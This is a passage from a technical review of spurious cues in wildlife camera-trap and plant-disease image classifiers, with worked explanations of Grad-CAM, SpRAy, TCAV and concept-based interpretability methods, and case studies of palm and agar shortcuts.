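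### Why detection came first

Most camera-trap systems now work in two stages. A detector draws a box around each animal, and a classifier identifies the species from the cropped image. Cropping improved accuracy at both known and new sites, so ecologists could adopt this method without knowing exactly what caused the accuracy gap between them.

In *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat*, Norman, Bischoff and colleagues (2022) tested species classifiers across types of forest in Malaysian Borneo, graded on a five-step scale from undisturbed to cleared. With whole images, the average F1 was 0.32 at new cameras in the same type of forest and 0.27 in types absent from training. Training on several types, with the number of images held constant, raised the F1 in unfamiliar types to 0.41. They then used MegaDetector, a widely used program that draws boxes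 around animals without identifying the species. Cropping the images to these boxes raised the overall F1 from 0.47 to 0.77, and the networks trained on crops reached 0.73 in unfamiliar types of forest.

Those figures exclude pictures in which the detector missed the animal, often because only a leg or tail was in view. Norman and colleagues acknowledge this as a drawback of the method. They also list scenery, lighting, camera position and distance as possible reasons for poor results at new cameras, without choosing among them.

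Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024), in *To crop or not to crop*, made the comparison on a much larger collection in which many species were rare. Adding a detector improved the average F1 across species by around 25%, and they reproduced the improvement on two public collections. They wanted to address two problems, small animals and unfamiliar ecosystems, but the overall figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from easing each one.

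Detectors also seem to generalize better to new places. In Beery and colleagues' experiment, the detectors' score fell from about 77 to 71 out of 100 on single images. Their error rose by roughly 30%, compared with 115% for the whole-image classifier. When the detectors could use the clearest frame in each burst, the increase was only about 5%. One likely reason is that a boulder that helps a model guess "coyote" gives it little help in drawing a box around the animal.

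This difference made it practical for one group to train a detector on millions of images from many projects and for local teams to add a classifier for their own species. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) compared such a two-stage system with two models that find and name animals in a single step. The classifier and the single-step models all learned 33 or 34 types of African animal from the same regional collection. Fergus tested both approaches on images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi that were not in that collection. The two-stage system named the species correctly in 90.1% of the images, and the single-step models in 55.6% and 54.7%.

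Much of the difference came from detecting the animal. The single-step models found nothing in about a quarter of the images, while the two-stage system missed only 1.6%. When they did find an animal, the single-step models named it correctly 72% of the time, compared with about 92% for the two-stage system, calculated from its reported figures. Fergus says the comparison isolates the architecture because the regional training data were the same. But the two-stage system used MegaDetector, which had been trained on millions of other images, and a classifier built on DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision model. Some of its advantage must come from that earlier training.

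The model's accuracy also varied little between desert, savanna and woodland, from 89.4% to 91.3%. Fergus takes this to suggest that the model does not rely on the backgrounds of any one habitat. However, all three test areas were new to the model, so if it had relied on the scenery at its training cameras, it could have lost a similar amount of accuracy in each.

### Accuracy in 2026

Fergus's British study, published in October 2026, indicates how well the standard method now performs. Fergus adapted an open classifier called DeepFaune to 28 British classes and paired it with MegaDetector. The adapted classifier scored an average F1 of 0.991 on held-out crops from Fergus's own archive. The whole system labelled 20,212 photographs from MammalWeb, a citizen-science project, with 88.8% accuracy. A second version, built on a newer release of DeepFaune, reached 90.6%.

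On the MammalWeb images, the first version's average F1 was about 0.85 if either squirrel label counted as correct for a red or grey squirrel, and 0.778 if the model had to name the exact species. The model got all three muntjac images and all three red squirrel images wrong, which lowers the stricter average. The other twelve species average about 0.91, so the drop from 0.99 is modest for species with enough pictures to judge. Fergus contrasts this drop with earlier work by Schneider and colleagues, whose best network fell from 95.6% accuracy at known locations to 68.7% at new ones.

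Fergus checked the outside images for overlap with the archive. Of 21,640 candidates, 1,039 were exact copies of archive pictures, so Fergus removed every burst that contained one. Other pictures from the same cameras could still have remained. On a stricter set of 1,850 images from contributors with no copies in the archive, the two versions scored 90.3% and 90.6%. Shared sites therefore do not seem to have inflated the main result, though 1,850 images are too few to rule out a difference of one or two points.

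As in 2018, more pictures from the same sites did not help. A classifier trained on a tenth of the crops, about 150 per class, did as well on the outside images as one trained on all 42,719. Fergus concludes that the ability to handle new places comes mostly from the base model's pretraining, and that further labelling should cover new sites and conditions.

On crops from the training sites, the F1 was 0.99 for both red and grey squirrels, but on the outside images, both versions of the model classified all three red squirrels as grey. The three pictures come from one burst, so they provide very little evidence about the error rate. Still, a trap that relied on either version to catch invasive grey squirrels would have caught a protected red squirrel.

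Keeping a camera in place does not solve the problem either, because its surroundings change. Jeon and colleagues first tested BioCLIP 2, a model trained on a broad range of biological images and text, without training it on the individual sites, although they provided the species expected at each one. Its accuracy, averaged over species, exceeded 90% at 161 of the 546 cameras but was between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

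The obvious next step is to train the model further on labelled pictures from the camera where it will be used. Jeon and colleagues did this at 20 cameras, each time training on all the pictures so far and testing on those from the next period, typically a month. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. They attribute the drop to having few pictures of the rarer species and to changes in the scenery and the mix of animals. Their test sets were balanced across species, so a model that had learned to predict the camera's usual animal would have scored poorly.

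Adjusting only a small part of the model, and correcting for how common each species was, raised the average to 82.2%. Training the same way on pictures from all periods, including later ones, raised it to 90.4%. Seasonal change is not the whole explanation, because ordinary retraining left the model worse than before at 214 of the 546 cameras even when the training pictures came from every period.

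Much larger drops occur between continents. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports that a version of CLIP adapted to African camera-trap images was right on 84.77% of African images and 16.17% of American ones. The model classified crops from a detector, so the wider scene is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop. The American images also show different species, and many of the errors may come from animals the model had never learned to name.

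### What remains in the crop

Because crops are rectangular, they always include some scenery around the animal, and developers usually add more on purpose. Fergus extended each box on every side by 20% of its longer side and then made it square. The original box then fills only about a quarter of the crop if it is twice as long as it is high, and about half if it is square. Jeon and colleagues enlarged their boxes by 50%, expressly to preserve some of the background.

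Other cues are on the animal itself, such as the colour cast that the invented tint model used. A camera on a low post photographs the animal from a different angle than one high on a tree, and a distant animal looks blurred when the software enlarges the crop. The same animals may also return repeatedly to a known site, and even a perfect cut-out would preserve their scars or markings.

Some systems also deliberately add information about the location. SpeciesNet, a global classifier from Google, rules out species that do not occur in the country where the camera is. This can prevent absurd answers, and unlike a shortcut, it is a rule that people can inspect and change.

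The detector can also mistake part of the scene for an animal. In the British study, MegaDetector drew boxes in 848 of 2,857 frames labelled empty, and the classifier then had to label whatever was inside. A few of these frames did contain an animal that the human reviewers had missed, but most of the boxes were on background. The first version of the classifier most often labelled them cat, fallow deer or sheep. The newer version changed some of the labels but could not reject any of the boxes, because it had no "empty" class. Since a fixed camera photographs the same stump every day, one such mistake could produce a long series of false sightings.

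## How localization methods work

Localization methods use a model's internals to identify what it relied on, which accuracy alone could not show for the plant and camera-trap classifiers. Most of those classifiers were convolutional networks, in which each layer passes a set of small filters over the picture. Each filter produces a *channel*, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern appears. In later layers, that pattern can be as large as an ear or a patch of fur. Many heat-map and concept methods start from the values in these channels.

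### From a class score to a heat map

Grad-CAM, one of the most common heat-map methods, usually works on the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues chose this layer in *Grad-CAM* (2016) because its channels respond to recognizable parts of objects and still record where those parts are. Later layers often lose this position information.

The first step gives each channel a weight. For every cell of the grid, the gradient measures how fast the class score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. The weight α of channel k is the average of its gradients over all Z cells:

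αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the score for a class such as "coyote", and Aₖ(i, j) is the value of channel k at row i and column j. The second step multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces any negative total with zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ(i, j))

L is the heat map. For two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it has only 14 by 14 cells, and software stretches it to cover the photograph. It can therefore highlight a bird's head but not a particular feather.

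Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values to show only the evidence for a class. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too. However, dropping these values also removes evidence against the class. If a boulder lowers the score for "bobcat", the bobcat map shows nothing where the boulder is.

An earlier method, CAM, produced similar maps, but developers had to rebuild and retrain many networks to use it. Grad-CAM works on existing convolutional networks and needs little computation, so a developer can run it on every test image.

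To test the maps, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright region and compared it with the box that people had drawn around the object. On ImageNet, the error rate was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for a method based on the gradients of individual pixels. A map passes this test by highlighting the object, even if the model relied on something else. A correct map for the invented scenery model would highlight the rocks and fail the test.

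### A worked example with four cells

Suppose that a network's last convolutional layer has a two-by-two grid of cells, and that in a picture of a tiger next to a palm tree, the tiger fills one cell and the palm another. A stripe channel has the value 4 in the tiger's cell, a palm channel has the value 6 in the palm's cell, and both are zero elsewhere. Raising any cell of either channel by 1 adds 0.5 to the score for "tiger", so both channels have a weight of 0.5.

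The heat map then has the value 0.5 × 4 = 2 on the tiger and 0.5 × 6 = 3 on the palm, so 60% of the heat is on the palm. A developer who saw this map would have good reason to suspect that the model relies on palms.

Suppose a second network uses the same two patterns and also the warm tint that one camera's flash gives to fur. Its tint channel has the value 8 in the tiger's cell and a weight of 0.5, which adds 4 units of heat. The tiger's cell now has 6 units and the palm's cell still has 3, so the share of heat off the animal falls to 33%. The second network therefore looks better by this measure, even though spurious features supply 7 of its 9 units, or 78%, compared with 60% in the first network.

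Keeping the channels apart reveals the problem:

| Channel | Heat on the tiger | Heat on the palm |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2 | 0 |
| Tint | 4 | 0 |
| Palm | 0 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM total | 6 | 3 |

Ideally, a concept method would produce each of the first three rows as a separate map. But someone would have to find the tint channel and recognize it as a colour cast. This is hard because real layers have hundreds of channels, a tint may affect many of them, and a single channel may respond to several unrelated things.

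Averaging the gradients can also make the map misleading. Suppose the palm channel's gradient is zero in the palm's cell and about 0.67 in each of the other three. The average is still 0.5, and the map still shows 3 units of heat on the palm, even though a slight change in the channel's value there would not affect the score.

### Sorting heat maps across a dataset

Each heat map explains one prediction for one photograph, and nobody can study tens of thousands of them. *Spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy, first sorts the maps into groups. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, developed it while comparing a neural network with an older type of classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Both classifiers had excellent test accuracy.

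Lapuschkin and colleagues made the heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output among the pixels so that the shares add up to the output. For some horse pictures, the network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted mostly a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Cutting it out weakened the older classifier's "horse" prediction considerably but hardly affected the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

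SpRAy makes a heat map for every image of a class, then uses spectral clustering to link similar maps and divide them into groups with few links between them. A person then examines examples from each group. SpRAy found four groups in the older classifier's horse pictures. The heat fell on the horse and rider in one group, and on wooden hurdles and other riding surroundings in another. In the other two, it fell on the source tag, with one group containing portrait-format pictures and the other landscape-format pictures.

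The tag probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares only where the heat falls in each heatmap, without information about what is there. The method should suit camera traps, where the scenery stays in place, but a tint on the fur would be harder to find.

SpRAy also uncovered, without a new collection of photographs, a shortcut in the neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software filled in the borders of the others. For aeroplanes, the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

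### Testing a concept that someone has named

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start with a concept instead of a picture. A user collects example images of the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images. As few as 30 examples were enough in some of their experiments. The network processes both sets, and a simple classifier learns to tell them apart by the activity they produce in one layer. The *concept activation vector* is the direction in that layer's activity that points most directly from the random images to the striped ones.

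The next step measures whether moving a little in that direction would raise the score for a class. For an image x, with v as the concept vector and h as the class score calculated from the layer's activity f(x), this sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The calculation multiplies each gradient by the matching entry of the concept vector and adds up the products to get S. The *TCAV score* is the share of a class's images for which S is positive. Since any set of images produces a vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images. They accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. As expected, the tests found that stripes mattered for "zebra" and red for "fire engine".

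This method does not show where a concept is in an image. The layer in the tiger example has three channels of four cells each, which become a single list of 12 numbers, and S is the sum of 12 products. We cannot tell from that sum which cells contributed to it. The TCAV score then combines the sums for all the images of the class.

The TCAV score also does not measure whether the concept is in the picture. In the tiger example, the gradients are the same for every photograph, so the TCAV score for tint would be 1 even if none of the photographs had a tint. It would mean only that adding a tint would raise the model's score for "tiger". The TCAV score also does not depend on the size of the effect, so a weak sensitivity counts as much as a strong one.

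TCAV can test for a feature that covers the whole picture, which heat maps are bad at showing. The example images don't have to come from the training data, so a researcher who suspects that a model is responding to the flash could give a set of photographs a warm cast and compare them with the originals.

The examples can also produce a vector for the wrong concept. When Kim and colleagues used a "CEO" vector to rank pictures of stripes, the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the example pictures included suits. A "lesion" vector learned from pictures of leaves on grey paper might likewise respond partly to the paper.

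### Presence and contribution

Comparing the concept with each cell separately can restore the location. This requires a vector with one entry per channel, which some methods obtain by averaging the original vector over all positions. The dot product of this vector and a cell's channel values gives one number per cell, and these numbers form a map.

*Why Fake?* (Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of map. A *presence map* marks the cells where the network's activity for a concept exceeds a threshold. A *contribution map* shows how much the concept in each cell changed the class score, compared with a baseline at which every concept is exactly at its threshold. If the tiger network had a rock channel with a value of 10 and a weight of zero, the rock would be brightest in the presence maps and would not appear in the contribution maps.

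Vanian and colleagues found a case of this in a deepfake detector, a network that separates genuine videos of faces from manipulated ones. Of the 16 concepts they extracted, one overlapped mainly with the background but had a negligible effect on the output, while another, active around the mouth, pushed the output strongly towards "fake". Anyone who saw only the presence map for the background concept might have wrongly concluded that the detector relied on the background.

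To check that the concepts mattered, Vanian and colleagues replaced one image's concept values with another's. The detector's answer then matched its answer for the second image 87% of the time. This suggests that the 16 concepts capture much of the information the detector uses, although some matches would occur by chance because there are only two possible answers.

### Finding concepts without naming them first

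Researchers can find out what a unit in a network responds to by collecting the image patches that activate it most, as they did with a classifier for the animals of Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. This works poorly when a unit responds to several things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small additional network meant to separate them. It turns a list of activity values into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and reconstructs the original list from it. Training reduces the reconstruction error while limiting the number of nonzero entries. Because a few entries must describe each input, an entry often comes to represent one recognizable thing.

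An autoencoder that receives a summary of the whole picture cannot show where a concept appears. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) therefore apply one to each image patch separately. They use CLIP, which divides a picture into small square patches and calculates a list of values for each. They smooth these values across similar regions to reduce noise before passing them to the autoencoder. The autoencoder has 8,192 concepts, about 12 of which are active in each patch. A concept's values across all the patches form its presence map. They name each concept with the word or phrase whose CLIP representation is closest to the concept's direction, also taking into account any broader concept it belongs to.

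The localization test used two image collections in which people had outlined objects, parts and background materials. The score is the area shared by a concept's map and an outline, divided by the total area they cover. The best-fitting concept for each outline in each picture scored an average of 44.3 out of 100 on one collection and 44.5 on the other. PatchSAE, an earlier method that also works on patches, scored 32.2 on the first.

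These figures are generous because the best match, chosen from thousands of concepts, can differ from picture to picture. When a single concept had to fit the same kind of object or part across all the pictures, the scores fell to 15.3 and 13.1. An auditor would want this consistency, so that a concept called "leaf edge" means the same thing in every picture. People were more positive, rating more than half of the concepts mostly or completely consistent when shown the regions where each was most active in five pictures. Neither test covers colour casts, so it is unclear whether the method would have separated tint from stripes.

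CFM supplies concepts from which a developer can build a new classifier, rather than explaining one already trained on leaves or animals. On ImageNet, a classifier built this way was slightly less accurate than one built directly on CLIP (78.9% versus 80.2%).

### Starting from words and outlines

Other recent methods get their concepts from a language model and find them in the picture with segmentation software, which outlines objects. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts with attributes proposed by GPT-4o, such as "yellow legs" for a green heron, and uses GroundedSAM to outline each attribute in the photographs. The concept vector is the average network activity for 100 outlined examples minus the average for 100 examples of other concepts. ConEx uses this vector to make a presence map, then multiplies that map by a relevance map, so that a region stands out only if it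 contains the concept and affected the prediction.

With a ResNet-50 network, the average overlap between ConEx's final maps and the object outlines was 0.76, compared with 0.75 for the next best method and 0.58 for Grad-CAM. Deleting ConEx's top-ranked pixels also lowered the classifier's confidence faster than deleting Grad-CAM's top-ranked pixels.

The high overlap is partly a weakness for finding shortcuts, however. Elisha and colleagues keep a concept only if GroundedSAM finds it in at least 15% of the class's pictures and its regions overlap the object enough. The palm beside the tiger would probably fail the second condition, even if the classifier relied on it heavily. The final map could then highlight only the tiger because ConEx had no concept for anything else. These tests used ordinary classifiers, not models known to rely on the background.

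*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) builds the explanation into the classifier. The system, SEG-MIL-CBM, uses CLIP to choose likely concepts for a picture and two other programs to locate and outline them. It scores each outlined segment for each class, gives every segment a weight, and adds up the weighted scores. Each segment's contribution is therefore a term in the class score, whereas Grad-CAM estimates contributions afterwards.

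The Waterbirds dataset consists of pictures of birds placed on land or water scenes. Most of the training pictures match the bird to its usual habitat, so the background is a spurious feature. The standard measure is accuracy on the group the classifier gets wrong most often, such as waterbirds on land. SEG-MIL-CBM reached 72.0%, compared with 65.1% for the best other concept-based classifier tested and 60.0% for ordinary training. A method that is designed to resist shortcuts, but doesn't explain its predictions with concepts, reached 92.9%.

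The explanations also made it possible to measure how much reliance on the background affected accuracy. In 1,000 Waterbirds pictures, removing the background segments raised worst-group accuracy from 70.5% to 78.1% and left average accuracy almost unchanged, so the system had still relied on the background to some extent.

On a separate bird collection, SEG-MIL-CBM scored 56.0% for locating annotated body parts, against 4.4% for random pixels. But ranking the same segments by CLIP's scores gave 55.9%, so nearly all of the localization came from the programs Eisenberg and colleagues started with. SEG-MIL-CBM's ranking was better at identifying what mattered to the classifier. Keeping only its top segment preserved the prediction in 90.5% of the pictures, compared with 84.9% for CLIP's ranking and 68.2% for a random segment.

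Eisenberg and colleagues suggest that the method helps when the shortcut and the object fall in different segments. A tint covers every segment, including the bird, and the system would not detect it unless the list of concepts included tint.

### When the concept's name is wrong

A map labelled "red wing" is useful only if the concept responds to red wings. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues checked this in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026). A *concept bottleneck model* scores a list of concepts, then uses the scores to predict the class. CUB, the standard collection for testing such models, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

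Developers usually train these models with the same concept labels for every photograph of a species, so a photograph can be labeled "red wing" even when the wing is out of sight. The labels match people's descriptions of the individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model can therefore do well on "red wing" by recognizing the species from another part of the bird.

To see whether this happened, Saralajew and colleagues built a model in which each concept score comes from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so there is no need to estimate the location from a heat map. They then measured how often the patch was close to the body part the concept described.

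| Training labels | Head concepts | Body concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every photograph of a species | 80% | 18% |
| Separate for each photograph | 59% | 46% |

With the usual labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts came mostly from the head, which is a good guide to the species. Separate labels reduced the problem, but the patch was still near the right place for only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts.

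The audit also tested a popular variant, the concept embedding model, by blurring the part of the bird that a concept described. The concept's score, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034, and blurring a random area caused about half that drop. Blurring the part still changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the model was using the part even though the concept's score barely changed.

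Plant disease models could easily develop the same fault. If developers gave every leaf from one field trial the same list of symptoms, a score called "yellow margin" could come to depend on the grey paper. A map of that score might reveal the error by showing heat on the paper, but a list of concept scores without maps would look like a sensible diagnosis.

### Searching for spurious concepts automatically

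All of these methods require a person to decide which concepts are suspicious. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (September 2026) tried to automate that step. They studied vision transformers with a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reconstructs the activity in one layer, while a transcoder learns to reproduce part of what the layers calculate. The transcoder's weights indicate how strongly a concept in one layer can affect a concept in a later one, regardless of the image. Chen and colleagues combined these weights with counts of how often two concepts are active together, because a large weight between concepts that never occur together means little.

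To search for shortcuts, the researchers find the concept that most affects the score for a class, such as "freight car", and list the concepts strongly linked to it. They then count how often each linked concept occurs with the main one in pictures of that class, and classify those that rarely do as spurious. The search produced "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds. Earlier research had found both, so these examples check the method against known answers.

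The links seem to affect predictions. For 50 ImageNet classes, Chen and colleagues disabled the ten concepts with the strongest links to each class. CLIP's average accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while disabling random concepts did not reduce it. Accuracy fell less in another model, DINO, from 76% to 62%.

The search would go wrong if its pictures shared the training data's bias. In the invented camera-trap project, camera A took 90 of the 100 coyote pictures, so the boulder in its pictures would have both a strong link to "coyote" and a high count. Chen and colleagues classify concepts with both as "causal", meaning that the model has good reason to use them. To avoid relying on one biased collection, they combine pictures from three. A wildlife team would likewise need pictures of coyotes in other places, and could also use them for a new-site test.

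Chen and colleagues also used the concepts to repair a CLIP-based classifier on Waterbirds. Disabling the background concepts raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 48% to 71% and lowered it for landbirds on land from 98% to 95%. But they found those concepts by comparing training pictures with land and water backgrounds, so they already knew the shortcut. They acknowledge that people must still interpret the concepts and that the links do not fully capture cause and effect.

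### What a developer needs

These methods differ in what they require besides pictures and access to the model's weights or internal activity.

| Method | Result | Further requirements | Explains an existing classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Where | None | Yes, if convolutional |
| SpRAy | Where, in groups | A person to interpret the groups | Yes |
| TCAV | Whether a chosen concept matters | Example pictures of the concept | Yes |
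| ConEx | What and where | Concept names and masks, both from other programs | Yes, but no maps for transformers |
| CFM | What and where | A trained autoencoder and a list of possible names | No, a new classifier is needed |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | What and where | Concept names, boxes and masks, with software to produce them | No, a new classifier is needed |
| Concept circuits | What, where, and links between concepts | A trained transcoder and pictures from several collections | Yes, for vision transformers |

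The masks and names matter most for unusual subjects. A segmentation program that can outline a bird's beak may fail to outline an early lesion, and a language model is unlikely to list "grey paper" as a feature of tomato blight.

Someone who can only send pictures to an online service and read its scores cannot use any method in the table. They can still run a masking test on each part of a picture in turn and map the results. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the resulting maps closely resemble Grad-CAM's but take far more computation.

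## Cases in which an explanation exposed the cue

In at least two studies, one of African mammals and one of sugar beet, an explanation revealed a spurious feature before the model had failed any test on new data. Such discoveries are rare, partly because few researchers have looked for them. For *Explainable deep learning in plant phenotyping*, Mostafa, Mondal and colleagues (2023) searched PubMed for publications on machine learning and the measurement of plant traits. They found 168 from 2022, but only 13 when they added "explainability" to the search terms.

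### Palms and porcupines

Miao, Gaynor and colleagues (2019), in *Insights and approaches using deep learning to classify wildlife*, wanted to know which visual features a network uses to identify animals, and whether people use the same ones. They thought the answer might also reveal biases in the data, but they were not responding to a failed test. They randomly divided 111,467 camera-trap images of the 20 most common species in Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique, into 85% for training, 5% for tuning and 10% for testing. Their network classified 87.5% of the test images correctly. Accuracy averaged 83.0% across species, ranging from 54.3% for reedbuck, an antelope, to 95.2% for civet.

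The researchers began with heat maps from a more detailed version of Grad-CAM, which were mostly reassuring. The maps highlighted the faces and tails of baboons and the black streaks on the rumps of impalas. For nine images of each species, team members informally compared the highlighted features with the ones people use to identify the animals. Agreement averaged 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The palms came to light when the team looked for features common to a whole species. They took 300 training images of each species and recorded the response of every neuron (here, a channel) in the last convolutional layer. They then calculated the *mutual information* between each neuron and each species:

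I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about whether an image shows species S, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains given the neuron's response A. A neuron scores high if its response greatly reduces this uncertainty. For each species, the team took the five highest-scoring neurons and looked at the nine 60-by-60-pixel image patches that activated each neuron most strongly.

The top porcupine neuron responded to palm plants, which appeared in most training images of porcupines. The second responded to quills and the third to bodies with faces. The patches for the fourth reedbuck neuron mostly showed the same piece of scenery, because one camera had taken a large share of the reedbuck pictures.

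The test score did not reveal the palm cue. Porcupine accuracy was 89.2%, slightly above the network's overall accuracy, and a random split would have put the same palms in the training and test images. The reedbuck score was low enough to warrant a closer look, but Miao and colleagues attributed it to the animal's resemblance to other antelopes and to pictures that were overexposed or showed the animal far away or only in part.

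Mutual information measures only the association between a neuron's responses and the labels, so the palm neuron would have ranked just as high if the later layers had ignored it. A second network with a different design, ResNet-50, also developed a palm feature for porcupines, so the finding was not specific to one network. However, both networks had learned from the same images, and neither result shows how much the palms affected a prediction.

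Miao and colleagues inferred that the network had learned to associate certain backgrounds with certain species, and warned that the link might disappear with more cameras. They did not test the network at new sites, remove the palms from the pictures or switch off the palm neuron. They could easily have run it on empty frames from the same cameras to see whether the palms alone produced the answer "porcupine". The link may also partly reflect where porcupines live. If porcupines in Gorongosa often shelter among palms, the cue would still help at some new sites in the park, as water helps to identify waterbirds.

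An earlier version, *A comparison of visual features used by humans and machines*, appeared in October 2018. Its abstract describes the ranking of neurons but, unlike the published article's abstract, does not mention biases in the data. By then Beery and colleagues had shown the general danger that accuracy could drop sharply at new sites. The ranking identified the particular plant, species and camera to check.

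The heat maps did expose a separate fault in the labels. One "misclassified" reedbuck picture showed an impala in the foreground and reedbuck as tiny black spots in the distance, and the network had predicted "impala". The project had saved each picture containing two species twice, once under each name. A random split could then put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set, where predicting the label learned in training would count as an error.

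### Sugar beet on agar

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Right for the Wrong Scientific Reasons*, trained networks to detect Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease of sugar beet. They sprayed plants with spores, punched discs two centimetres wide from the leaves, and laid them on agar, a nutrient jelly. They prepared discs from untreated plants the same way. They photographed the discs daily for five days, producing 504 images of healthy discs and 1,906 of infected ones. They kept all images of a disc together when splitting the data into training and test sets, so the network could not score well by recognizing individual discs.

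The hyperspectral camera recorded many narrow bands of light, including some in the infrared. Three of the bands were also combined into colour images. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on healthy and infected discs, so a model that called every disc infected would score 50%. The network that used colour images scored 88%, and the one that used hyperspectral images scored 99%.

The 99% score made the researchers suspicious because only about half of the infected discs had visible spots. The score was possible, since infrared light can reveal damage that people cannot see, but they decided to find out what the network was using.

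They made Grad-CAM maps and grouped them with a variant of SpRAy. They had already noticed different patterns in individual maps, so the grouping mainly showed how common each pattern was. The hyperspectral network's maps highlighted large areas of leaf for healthy discs but the agar for infected discs, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The colour network's maps highlighted the spots when they were visible, but often the agar when they were not.

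The team then averaged the light reflected from 100 pixels of agar in each group and found that agar under infected discs had a different spectrum from agar under healthy ones. This measurement did not involve a network, so it was independent evidence that the cue was in the data.

The cue probably arose by accident. The team's account of the experiment describes real differences in the agar and no step that added them, whereas they state plainly that they corrupted the images of a toy dataset on purpose. They also had to construct a test set without the agar cue. If they had planted the cue, they could have used the original images. However, the list of contributions in the journal version, *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, mentions "the creation of a version with confounders", which could suggest that they did plant it.

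The infection may have changed the agar, or the healthy and infected discs may have been on different batches. Either way, the cue would be useless on a farm, where leaves do not lie on agar.

### Training the network to ignore the agar

A plant physiologist reviewed the maps and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis. Schramowski and colleagues therefore marked everything outside the leaf disc and retrained the network from the same starting weights, with a penalty for sensitivity to the marked area. In simplified form, the new loss was

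loss = label error + λ₁ Σ (A × g)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The gradient g measures how much a slight change in each value of the last convolutional layer would affect the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. A is 1 over the background and 0 over the leaf, so only sensitivity to the background adds to the second term. The third term is a standard penalty on large weights θ. The team set λ₁ to 20 for the hyperspectral network, so a gradient of 0.5 over the agar would add 20 × 0.5² = 5 to the loss.

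After retraining, the maps highlighted only the leaf and, on infected discs, often the spots. This is weak evidence that the network had stopped using the agar, because the penalty acts on the same gradients that Grad-CAM uses to make its maps, and the team chose λ₁ by looking at the maps. Each cell in the last layer also receives input from a wide area of the picture, so a cell over the leaf can carry information about the agar next to it.

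A masking test provided better evidence. The team replaced the background of every test image with a uniform one, using either the average spectrum of the backgrounds or the average spectrum of whole images. The journal version, *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, gives these balanced accuracies for the hyperspectral network:

| Training | Original background | Average of backgrounds | Average of whole images |
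|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 81% | 50% |
| With the penalty | 95% | 87% | 82% |

Replacing the agar with a uniform background removed the cue. The ordinary network lost 18 points with one replacement and 49 with the other, while the corrected network lost 8 and 13. The ordinary network had therefore depended on the background much more, and the penalty had changed the corrected network's behaviour as well as its heat maps.

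The size of that dependence is less certain. A score of 50% is no better than giving every disc the same answer, but the ordinary network must have learned something useful about the leaves to score 81%. The average of whole images mixes leaf and agar, so it probably produced a background unlike any in training, which could have lowered the score by itself. In another of the team's experiments, a network trained only on discs with replaced backgrounds scored 86% on such images but 56% on the originals. Its training images contained no real agar, so it could not have learned to rely on it, yet the unfamiliar background still lowered its score by 30 percentage points.

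The penalty did not work as well on the colour network. The team tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000 but could not make the network ignore the background entirely. After correction, the hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths beyond the visible range. The colour images do not contain those wavelengths, and a penalty cannot add the missing information.

Schramowski and colleagues also tried the correction on a cue they had planted. They added a patch to one corner of each picture in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. The shade of the patch matched the label in the training images and was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 97% on the training images but only 48% on the test images. Penalizing its sensitivity to the patch raised the test score to 85%. Adding three copies of each training picture with the patch randomized had the same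 effect, and adding a single copy raised the score to 82%. Adding copies also works for models without usable gradients.

An explanation is a useful warning only if people react to it. In an online study of 106 people, the same team described a simple rule for classifying black-and-white patterns, then showed participants the answers of an AI system whose accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. Participants who saw correct explanations, or none, came to trust that the system had learned the rule. Those who saw explanations that pointed to the wrong squares did not trust it significantly more at the end than at the start. These participants could recognize a wrong explanation because they had been told the correct rule, which would be harder for someone who does not know which parts of a leaf matter.

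### Explaining a failure in Senegal

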